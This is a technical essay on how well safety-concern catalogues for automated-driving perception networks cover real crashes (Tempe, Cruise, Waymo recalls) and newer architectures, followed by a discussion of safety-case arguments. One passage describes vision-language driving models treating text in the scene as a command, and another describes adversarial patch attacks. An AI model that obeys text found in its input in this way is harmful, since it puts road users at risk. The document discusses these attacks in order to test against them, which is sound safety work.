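The first Bosch list appeared in January 2020, almost two years after the Tempe crash. Abrecht and colleagues released a first version of the revised list in September 2023, a few weeks before a serious crash in San Francisco, and the journal version followed in 2024. If their list covers the Tempe crash, they may have learned from that crash. The Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026 are a better test of whether the list anticipates failures, because they came after it was published.

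### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. It obtained the car's data from Uber and reconstructed what the software had made of the pedestrian:

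| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
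| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes in classification were harmful because the software used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. After each change, it treated the pedestrian as an object that had just appeared. The software also assigned likely goals to objects, such as following a lane, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, this is why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

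When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about sudden braking after false alarms. The car was still going 39 mph when the safety operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

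The changing classification belongs under brittleness in the 2024 list, and the text of that list would have prompted a suitable test. The 2020 text would not have prompted one, although its authors could in principle have learned from the crash, because the NTSB had adopted its crash report two months earlier.

The failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk fits only a broad entry, insufficient coverage of the operational design domain. A team using that entry would have thought to test for such crossings only if it had also listed the places where people cross. The deleted tracking history and the braking delay are outside the list's scope because they resulted from design decisions about how to use perception output.

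After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This supports the NTSB's explanation, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show how much each change mattered.

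### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation that included a technical analysis, which it published in redacted form. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in these documents.

The woman stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and the software had already been tracking her for more than half a minute. The car accelerated towards her because a learned model predicted that she would be out of its way in time. She left its lane but stopped in the next one. The software's predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

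The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise software stopped tracking her, and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided contact. The software ordered braking about half a second later, because it had detected something in the space ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

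The car then misidentified the impact as a side collision. Koopman attributes this partly to the car's own body, which hid much of the woman from the laser scanners. The car came to a stop, but after a twentieth of a second it began to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

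The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. The 2024 list covers the intermittent recognition of an injured person mainly under rare cases, and that entry would probably not have led engineers to the right test. Cruise employees described tracking the pedestrian in such an incident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". People who thought so after the crash would hardly have chosen to test this case beforehand. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

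The unconsidered collision and the decision to pull over are outside the list's scope because they belong to prediction and planning.

### Waymo recalls, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recall documents are much shorter than these two investigations, but some describe how the car first responded, which gives some indication of what it perceived.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had probably detected the bus, since they had begun to respond correctly. Waymo also states in the report that it designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles. This suggests a conflict between two rules of behaviour, which would be outside the scope of the fourteen concerns.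 But the software may also have stopped detecting the lights or the arm, which would be a perception failure.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something unusual but did not recognise that it could not pass. Abrecht and colleagues include judging where a car can drive among their examples of perception tasks, so misjudging the water would fall within their scope. This failure again fits only the entry on coverage of the ODD. That entry could easily lead a team to collect images of rain, but the team would test several depths of standing water only if someone thought of flooding separately.

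In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA (2026)). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* reports that this happened because some cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards and others did not recognise the closed zone.

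The list excludes planning problems, such as a car having the wrong priorities. Failing to recognise the roadworks zone would be a perception problem, and the entry on coverage would probably have been specific enough to address it. Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so a team that checked its data against a description of freeway conditions should have thought of them.

Waymo announced two more recalls in November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers used hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The software may have misread the gesture, or read it correctly and given priority to something else. We cannot assign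 this failure to a group without knowing which happened.

### Where the failures fall

The table sorts the failures from the five better-documented cases.

| Case | Failure | Group | Specific test beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | The classification keeps changing | Named in 2024, under brittleness | Yes, from the 2024 text |
| Tempe | No allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk | Broad entry: coverage of the ODD | Only with a list of places where people cross |
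| Tempe | Tracking history deleted | Outside scope | No |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Intermittent recognition of a person after a collision | Broad entry: rare cases | Unlikely |
| San Francisco | No memory of a person who has disappeared from tracking | Absent, or outside scope | No |
| San Francisco | Car moves off after the impact | Outside scope | No |
| School buses, recall of December 2025 | Car moves off too early | Probably outside scope | No |
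| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car does not treat the water as impassable | Broad entry: coverage of the ODD | Possibly |
| Construction zones, recall of June 2026 | Car does not recognise the closed zone | Broad entry: coverage of the ODD | Probably |
| Construction zones | Wrong priority among hazards | Outside scope | No |

The totals depend on how finely one divides each crash into separate failures. But only one failure has an entry that describes it closely, and the crash it comes from happened years before the list appeared. Most of the others fall under broad entries or outside the list's scope.

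Memory is the best candidate for an absent concern. A network without recurrence retains nothing about a person it no longer detects. This is a limitation of exactly the kind of network that Abrecht and colleagues cover. They could reply that remembering objects is the job of the tracker, a separate component, which would put the problem outside their scope. Either way, none of their fourteen headings would lead an engineer to test what the car does when a nearby pedestrian disappears from its sensors. Nobody would need to imagine the San Francisco crash to write such a test, because a child crouching in front of the bumper would serve as well. (Cruise may have used other kinds of network, so this is a point about the list and not a finding about the crash.)

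The list's stated scope excludes some failures, so omitting them is not a mistake, but a team that used only this list would miss them. In San Francisco, in the school-bus cases and in the cases with hand signals, the cars stopped and then moved off too soon. STPA would help here because applying its prompt "stopped too early" to braking leads directly to the scenario of a car that releases its brakes while the bus still has its stop arm out.

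### Missing from the list, or known and not fixed

A crash can also involve a problem that people already knew about, in which case adding it to a list would not have been enough.

This was true in Tempe. Uber trained its safety operators to handle pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while the software was driving. Uber's test cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times. So the company knew about these pedestrians but relied on operators to deal with them, and the software still made no allowance for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of the software's limitations. Uber's automated-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time, so it is unclear who would have acted on a better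 catalogue.

The school-bus problem was on record by December 2025, and Waymo reported that it had already updated the software on all affected vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the update. The problem therefore continued after Waymo had identified it and tried to fix it. The update may still have helped, since Waymo's cars may have driven more miles afterwards, or people may have become more likely to report incidents.

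Five months after the recall for construction zones, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said three of them had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then issued the new recall for closed freeway lanes. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem and was still working on a remedy.

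A team that marks an entry on its list as resolved once the software has changed may stop looking for the problem. It would be safer to keep the original test, repeat it on every new version and reopen the entry if the same failure appears on the road again.

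## What new network architectures showed to be missing

A list of safety concerns can also become outdated when developers adopt a different kind of network. Abrecht and colleagues limited their fourteen concerns to systems that meet several assumptions, and newer driving systems violate most of those assumptions.

| Assumption in the 2024 list | System that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The network only perceives | End-to-end models, which turn camera images into a planned path |
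| There is no feedback loop | End-to-end models again, because their steering changes what the cameras record next |
| The network is not recurrent | Detectors that carry information from frame to frame |
| Training is supervised, including semi- and self-supervised variants | Models refined by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving instead of supplying correct answers |
| The output describes the scene in detail, such as a class for every pixel | Vision-language models, which can answer in free text |
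| The system stays fixed, with no new type of sensor or way of combining sensors | Cars built on another company's model, which may change with each release |

They add in one sentence that end-to-end driving brings further learning methods and challenges, but they do not describe them.

If one of the fourteen entries would have led an engineer to a test that reveals a problem outside these limits, that problem is a new form of an old concern, by the same criterion used for the crashes.

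### Networks that remember their mistakes

*OnlineBEV* (2025) compares two ways a detector can use past video frames. The detector can process a fixed number of recent frames together each time, or it can keep a running summary and update it with every frame. The second, recurrent method covers a longer history with little extra computer memory. *OnlineBEV* uses it and reports the best camera-only detection score at the time on nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

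The design of *ExQuery* (2026) makes it easy to see how an error could travel from one frame to the next. After each frame, the detector stores its most confident predictions, including each object's position, class scores and internal features. It then adjusts the stored positions for the car's own movement:

a(t+1) = T(t+1)⁻¹ · T(t) · a(t)

Here a(t) is the object's predicted state, and T(t) converts coordinates measured from the car at time t into fixed ones. The detector processes these stored objects alongside new candidates and the next image. Because it selects stored objects by confidence, a confident false detection, or "ghost", can be carried forward just as a real object is. *RCT-AD* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which features from blurred or partly hidden images can enter the memory and affect later perception, prediction and planning.

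*ARB4WM* (2026) tested how long such errors last, using recurrent agents in simulated control tasks instead of cars. The researchers disturbed the agents' images during either the first or the second half of a run. Disturbing the first half generally did more damage, although the number of disturbed frames was the same. Performance also fell substantially when they disturbed only every other frame, which suggests that the clean frames in between did not fully clear the memory. Memory may not explain the whole difference between the halves, because an agent that starts badly also ends up in a worse position, which makes the rest of its task harder.

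*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measured how long driving models fail when a scene contains a misleading pattern. Failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. On highways, the average was 7.8 for a model with a memory bank and 6.9 for one that processes part of its input frame by frame. This difference is smaller than the reported spread for either model, and a pattern that stays in view could repeatedly mislead even a model without memory. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of memory, but they show that a safeguard requiring three to five frames to agree could accept the error.

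Persistent errors deserve a new entry because the 2024 entry on brittleness would lead an engineer to look for detections that flicker, not for a mistake that stays. A suitable test would corrupt a few frames of a video, return to clean frames and count how many the network needs to recover. Ordinary trackers have always carried errors forward too, but engineers can read the positions stored in a tracker, while a recurrent network's memory may consist of numbers with no obvious meaning.

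Designers disagree about the remedy. *PQR3D* (2026) argues that persistent memory has several limitations, so it processes short windows of frames and carries nothing over between them. This limits how long an error can last, but also how long the detector can keep track of a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van. *MomADv2* (2026) keeps a memory for planning and clears it when the scene changes or a frame arrives at an unexpected interval. It also reads the memory before adding the current frame, so that a correction cannot reinforce itself. Given the San Francisco crash, removing memory altogether does not seem safer. A catalogue for recurrent networks should cover both information lost too soon and errors kept too long.

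### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

Some end-to-end models produce object detections as an intermediate step in planning a path. Others produce only the path, perhaps with a written explanation, so engineers cannot directly calculate how many pedestrians the model misses. Even when detections are available, a good detection rate may be a poor predictor of whether the car will stop.

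*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated encounters in which another vehicle threatens to cause a collision. The model DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9% of its collisions, and a second model, SparseDrive, had done so before 95.8%. The criterion was lenient, since a vehicle counted as detected if recall was at least 0.5, which allows many missed detections. But DiffusionDrive's recall was 0.91 within 15 metres, so planning seems to be a larger problem than detection.

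In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether the obstacle was present, with a score of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

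The team then removed one input at a time, using recordings of real driving. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. Replacing the written reasoning had even less effect. In another simulated test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

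Even when the model could replan as it approached, the car hit a stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 simulated scenes where it had to brake. Cercola and colleagues then changed the planning step to steer paths away from the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied, and the car did not hit the vehicle in any of the scenes. The network could therefore produce a safe path without retraining, but the information about the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

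The cause may be a data bias, which is already on the 2024 list. People rarely drive fast towards a stationary obstacle, so in recordings of human driving a car's recent speed is usually a good guide to what it does next, and a model can learn to rely on it. But a perception team working from the data bias entry would check whether the network detects the obstacle, and Alpamayo-1.5 would probably pass. A separate entry for detected hazards that do not affect the plan seems justified.

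Researchers draw different conclusions about which part of the driving system to retrain. *Model-Aware Generation* leaves perception unchanged and retrains only the planning layers. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains perception to avoid the errors that matter most for safety, and reports that this reduces collisions in end-to-end models. Both findings can be right, because a vehicle that counts as "detected" may still be detected late or placed at the wrong distance. Better perception can therefore help even when few vehicles are missed entirely.

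### Small steering errors that grow

Developers often test driving models on recorded scenes, in what are called open-loop tests. The model proposes a path from each image, but the next image comes from the recording, whatever path the model proposed. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, such tests cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the model recovers from them. They may not even measure whether the model uses the cameras. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input left common open-loop scores almost unchanged.

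In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's path and the simulator renders the view from the car's new position. A slightly wrong turn then produces a view that is rare in recordings of human driving, so the model is more likely to err again.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between planning turns and driving them, using 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets. In an open-loop benchmark, four models successfully planned 86% to 95% of the turns. When they had to drive turns in the simulators, they completed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass criteria were looser. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles. In most failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it, failed to take the turn, or stalled.

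To find out how small an error could cause a failure, the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction in turns that three models normally completed. Rotating it in the more harmful direction caused failures in 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The researchers also corrected the direction of each new plan in 71 failed turns, typically by less than 2°. This rescued 36 turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued three.

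Explanations for the gap between the two kinds of test differ. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes it to errors that grow over time, other road users who do not react, and unfamiliar data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cites another that emphasises the differences between simulated and real images and between the goals of training and driving. If the simulated images were the main cause, the existing entry on domain mismatch would cover the problem.

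Gao and colleagues have fairly good evidence against that explanation for turns. In one simulator, four of the models they tested completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns, and poor image rendering did not account for the failures they examined. Recorded human drives, when replayed in the simulator, completed 88% to 100% of the turns, which shows that the turns were possible. It does not show that the images were good enough, because a replayed drive does not depend on them.

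Errors that change a network's own input should therefore have their own entry. A team could address distributional shift over time and domain mismatch, the nearest entries on the 2024 list, and still have a car whose errors steer it into unfamiliar positions. Robotics researchers have long known about this problem, so it is missing because of the list's scope, not because the problem is new.

### Language models that answer without looking

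A vision-language model processes images and text together. Developers of driving systems often adapt a general model trained by another organisation.

Vision language models can produce hallucinations, which *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines as plausible but false details that have no basis in the image. An ordinary detector also reports objects that are not there, but engineers can check its output against labelled positions. A free-text description is harder to check because many different wordings can be correct.

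A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested twelve models with clear images, 15 kinds of degraded images and no images. The models often scored about as well without images as with clear ones. One reason is that the answers in such datasets are unbalanced. In the dataset they based their test on, "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. They rebalanced the questions for their own test, but the models could still guess plausible answers from general knowledge and the wording of the questions.

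*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models answer questions without enough evidence. It asks each question twice about the same scene, once with all the views needed to answer it and once without something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a vehicle is moving. In the second case, the model should decline to answer.

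On 2,830 test questions, five models answered 30% to 71% of the versions with incomplete evidence instead of declining. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, correctly answered 83% of questions about motion when it had all the evidence. But it both answered the complete version correctly and declined the incomplete one for only 1% of these questions.

Training on such pairs greatly improved the results, and two of the models then answered fewer than 2% of the incomplete versions. The training and test questions came from the same dataset and left out evidence in similar ways, so this does not show that the models would detect other kinds of missing evidence. The models were also fairly small. Larger ones may do better, though a car's hardware limits the size of model that developers can use.

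Answering without evidence is mainly a new form of two concerns already catalogued, unreliable confidence and performance tests that don't account for safety. Engineers who took those concerns seriously would already check a network's output when its input is poor, and they can extend that check by removing the image.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) gives a more favourable view of language-based driving systems, finding that they withstood most sensor problems better than driving models without language, though still not well enough. Xie and colleagues warn that apparent resilience may come from unbalanced data and weak scoring. A model that hardly uses the image will give much the same answer when the image gets worse, so robustness results are convincing only if the model also fails when the image is missing.

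### Undisclosed data and written commands

The data entries in the 2024 list assume that somebody on the project can inspect the training data. If the provider of a general model does not disclose its data, the car maker cannot check whether the test images were in it, how accurate the labels were or which groups of people it underrepresents. Leakage, poor labels and bias are old concerns, but the usual checks for them require access to the data. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) frames this as a question of what model providers "upstream" and safety specialists "downstream" owe each other. A catalogue could usefully add an entry for evidence that only the provider has, and require engineers to review it whenever the provider releases a new version.

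A vision-language model may also treat text in the scene, such as a phrase on a poster, as a command, because it processes its instructions and the text in an image within the same network. A traffic-sign detector can misread a sign, but it cannot follow written instructions.

It seems better to treat this as a new concern than to list it under brittleness with other attacks on the camera image. Abrecht and colleagues limit brittleness to changes in the input that leave its local meaning the same, but a written command changes the meaning, and the model may read it perfectly. Harmless text, such as directions meant for lorry drivers, could have the same effect as a deliberate attack, so it seems better to test the car with ordinary signs as well as misleading ones.

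*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives examples in which a small change to the text supplied alongside the images caused a model to plan an unsafe path, although its written reasoning remained correct. In one case, the model planned to move when the car should have stayed still. The changed text was part of the model's normal input and did not come from a sign, so the examples cannot show how often a poster would change a car's path.

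### Training on generated scenes

Closed-loop training needs views from places where the recording car never drove, so developers reconstruct streets from recordings or generate new scenes. Developers also need dangerous situations, which Cercola and colleagues note are rare in recorded driving because people usually avoid them. Abrecht and colleagues are more cautious about relying on synthetic data and recommend recording in varied real conditions, because this captures details that nobody thought to specify.

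Gao and colleagues provide evidence for both positions. They trained a lane-keeping model, which was not designed for sharp turns, on recorded drives. They then let it drive in AlpaSim, one of the three simulators, and trained it further on situations that its own driving had led to.

| Simulator | Turns completed before training | Turns completed after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
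| AlpaSim (used for training) | 19% | 76% | 57 |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% | 45 |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% | 44 |

More than three quarters of the gain carried over to simulators that the team had not used for training. Part of the gain came from the recorded drives, which alone raised the result in AlpaSim to 51%. Training on situations that the model's own driving had led to also helped outside AlpaSim, since removing them lowered the final results by 9 to 15 points across the three simulators.

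In a less encouraging follow-up experiment, the team pushed the car off course during turns and trained it to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for the same time without the new data. But it was no better at completing ordinary turns in any simulator. Testing only on the generated errors it had trained on would have made the car seem much safer.

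Existing entries cover these problems well. Abrecht and colleagues mention unrepresentative synthetic data under domain mismatch, and the Siemens list of 24 hazards has a separate entry for it. The data leakage entry covers repeated use of the same test. In the turning study, developers had trained each of five models, or reported its results, on one of the three simulators. These models completed 64% of turns on that simulator but 36% on the other two. Some had never trained on the scenes, but Gao and colleagues point out that their developers may have selected them for their scores. Abrecht and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation can leak information from a test set in this way. Generated scenes therefore require stricter use of the existing entries, including a final test in a simulator that played no part in development.

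### How lists and standards have responded

Researchers seem to have responded mainly by writing separate lists for new kinds of system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) covers networks that learn how their surroundings change, and includes a category for state and memory. It distinguishes between whether the current estimate contains an error and whether later updates retain that error. A test for recurrent detectors needs the same distinction.

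*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) derives its list from a systematic literature review and links development problems to failures on the road. The list includes poor detection of underrepresented groups, which is already on the Bosch list, and cars that break traffic rules to satisfy a user's command, which the Bosch list omits because a perception network takes no commands. The review also identifies the aftermath of an accident as a gap in training data, and an entry that specific is far more likely to prompt a useful test than a general entry on rare cases.

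Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts struggle to identify all the risks of end-to-end driving with existing safety analyses. *UniSTPA* revises STPA, a method that lists safety concerns by starting from unsafe control actions, to cover the whole life cycle from gathering information to deployment. This includes closed-loop training, so analysts can record problems at that stage, such as training only on generated errors.

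Standards have moved more slowly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) concentrates on machine learning but explicitly does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* examined whether ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are sufficient for language models in vehicles and, using the example of a delayed steering command, concluded that the solutions in both are incomplete. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 gives only a few short sections to value alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people want).

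ISO marked the 2024 document for revision on 10 February 2026. It had planned a second part in the same format, a publicly available specification titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but dropped it on 16 March. By then, ISO had already listed a proposal for a full International Standard to replace that part. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for the new series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology. Later parts can then add requirements for specific AI methods.

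This structure would make it easier to add rules for recurrent or end-to-end networks, but neither project's scope mentions them. The terminology is also changing, from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the 2024 document to "AI errors" in the scope of the new series. A separate DIN project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on 2 June 2026 and is still based on the 2024 document.

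For now, developers of end-to-end systems have few agreed requirements specific to their designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that public evidence for the safety of these systems still consists mostly of benchmark scores. It expects practical systems to need additional mechanisms that monitor or limit the learned planner while the car is driving. If such a mechanism detects that a planned path is dangerous, it could stop the car from following it, even if nobody had listed the reason the network chose that path.

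## Arguments that nothing important is missing

Suppose a team has tested a pedestrian detector against every entry in a catalogue and fixed each problem it found. The team still cannot conclude that the detector is safe, because a problem outside the catalogue could cause a crash. The team also has to argue that unlisted concerns do not make the detector unsafe, and this premise is easy to leave unstated.

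Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, give the example of a safety case for the keypad on a medical device. The argument is that the keypad's design will not cause entry errors because the designers have dealt with users pressing two keys at once, ambiguous markings, and single presses that register twice. This relies on an unstated rule that if the designers have dealt with all the errors they identified, they have dealt with all the errors that matter. Goodenough and colleagues state the rule explicitly and add an exception for cases where the designers have failed to identify some of the errors.

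A "defeater" is a reason for doubt, and there are three types. For the pedestrian detector, a test in which it misses somebody would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim directly. Wrong labels in the test data would be an undermining defeater, because they make the evidence unreliable. An unlisted concern would be an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the conclusion in doubt even if every premise is true. More testing of the listed concerns would not remove that doubt.

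Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, make the premise that no case is missing a formal part of the safety case. In their example, an electrician who has installed a light argues that it is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. A separate "sideclaim" must establish that these are the only cases to consider. The sideclaim fails because all three parts could work today and wear out soon. Checking them was enough to show that the light works now, but the customer also wanted it to keep working.

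For finished safety cases, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a simple default for combining doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

doubt in the conclusion = sum of the doubts about each listed concern + doubt about the sideclaim

Suppose engineers have a doubt of 0.1% about their control of each of fourteen concerns, and a doubt of 5% about whether the list is sufficient. Their total doubt is 6.4%. Halving the doubt about all fourteen concerns would reduce the total only to 5.7%, so further work on the listed concerns would help little.

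### Why the list need not be complete

It would be enough if the unlisted concerns together added acceptably little risk. Abrecht and colleagues ask for this weaker premise when they discuss data coverage: developers should argue that the unknowns contribute sufficiently little to the residual risk. As a formula, the requirement is

R_listed + R_unlisted ≤ R_acceptable

where R_listed is the risk that listed concerns still pose after mitigation. (A crash that involves both a listed and an unlisted concern should count only once.) A team could overlook a hundred concerns and still meet this requirement if they hardly ever caused harm.

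Small omissions can add up, though. Suppose a company accepts ten serious crashes per billion kilometres and expects six from listed concerns. An unlisted concern that causes 0.1 crashes per billion kilometres looks negligible, but fifty of them would cause five more crashes, bringing the total to eleven and exceeding the limit. A team that considers omissions one at a time and dismisses each as too small could therefore be wrong about the total.

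A system can be safe even if its list of safety concerns is incomplete, because one safeguard may protect against several problems. Abrecht and colleagues point out that combining sensors can help with both misleading patterns and unstable detections. A radar added to address those two problems may also detect an obstacle that the camera misses for a reason nobody has listed.

Conversely, a complete list does not guarantee safety, because remedies can interfere with one another. In their power-grid study, Schnitzer and colleagues warn that making a model more robust can lower its overall performance enough that it fails another requirement. They tell teams to recheck the other requirements after each change.

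The weaker premise is more likely to be true, but nobody can establish it by inspecting the list. Establishing it requires evidence about how the system behaves, including in situations not chosen for their relevance to a listed concern. Arguing from how the list was made is easier, and people do this in five main ways: they cite its categories, a fully examined grid, agreement with other lists, sources that stopped yielding new entries, or reviewers who looked for gaps.

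### Categories that cover everything

The Siemens list of 24 AI hazards uses five life-cycle stages. Every activity in a project belongs to one of these stages, so they plausibly cover the whole life cycle, but the list could still be missing hazards within a stage.

Only two hazards, data drift and concept drift, belong solely to the last stage, maintenance. Neither describes a faulty update, such as a retrained network that fails to recognise something its predecessor could. Retraining arguably returns the project to the modelling stage, where other hazards apply, but an engineer who filters the list for maintenance, as the method recommends, would not see those hazards.

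Categories are more useful for finding gaps than for ruling them out. An empty or nearly empty category is worth checking for missing concerns. For example, the 2020 Bosch list had no entry for model building, and sorting its nine concerns by life-cycle stage would probably have revealed the gap.

Some classifications must logically cover every case. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, so every scenario falls into one of four areas. But one of those areas contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, which nobody can list.

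ISO also divides the causes of hazardous events among several standards. For example, ISO/SAE 21434, not ISO 21448, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. A sticker that makes a network misread a stop sign could be missed under both standards. The safety team may consider it an attack and leave it to the security team, which may see no vulnerability because nobody has broken into the car.

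The same risk arises within a single project. A worked example by BSI, the British standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that recognises traffic signs. It covers functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that developers address hardware failures and computing platform faults elsewhere. This division is sensible, provided somebody checks that those failures and faults are in fact addressed.

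### A grid with every cell examined

An analyst who has examined every cell of a grid, such as the 884 cells of CV-HAZOP, can argue more precisely that nothing important is missing, but must still show that every real problem corresponds to a cell.

A designer can check some systems exhaustively. A keypad with twelve keys, for example, has exactly 66 pairs of keys that a user could press together, and the designer can check them all because the manufacturer decided the number of keys.

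Nobody decides what may appear on a road, so the rows of a grid for a perception network are a selection, and filling in the cells cannot show that the selection was right. A team can still test its grid against failures that were not used to make it. A failure that fits no cell suggests that a row or column is missing, and one that fits an empty cell suggests that an analyst overlooked something.

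### Lists that agree

Agreement between lists of safety concerns is evidence that they cover everything important only if the lists were compiled independently. Several of the best-known lists were not, because they derive from the nine concerns that Willers and colleagues published in 2020.

| Later work | Connection to the 2020 list |
|---|---|
| 24 AI hazards (2023) | Cites the 2020 paper for eight hazards, and a survey that shares an author with it for seven. Together the two works support 11 of the 24. |
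| Driverless train (2024) | Names the 2020 list as the first compilation and uses the 24 hazards as its expansion. The lead author is the same as for the 24 hazards. |
| Fourteen concerns (2024) | Revises the 2020 list directly. Two of the four authors also wrote the earlier paper. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Drew inspiration from the concept of safety concerns, according to Abrecht and colleagues. |

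All three later lists include brittleness, poor labels and changes in the world over time. This agreement adds little independent support for the 2020 paper, because the overlap largely comes from that paper.

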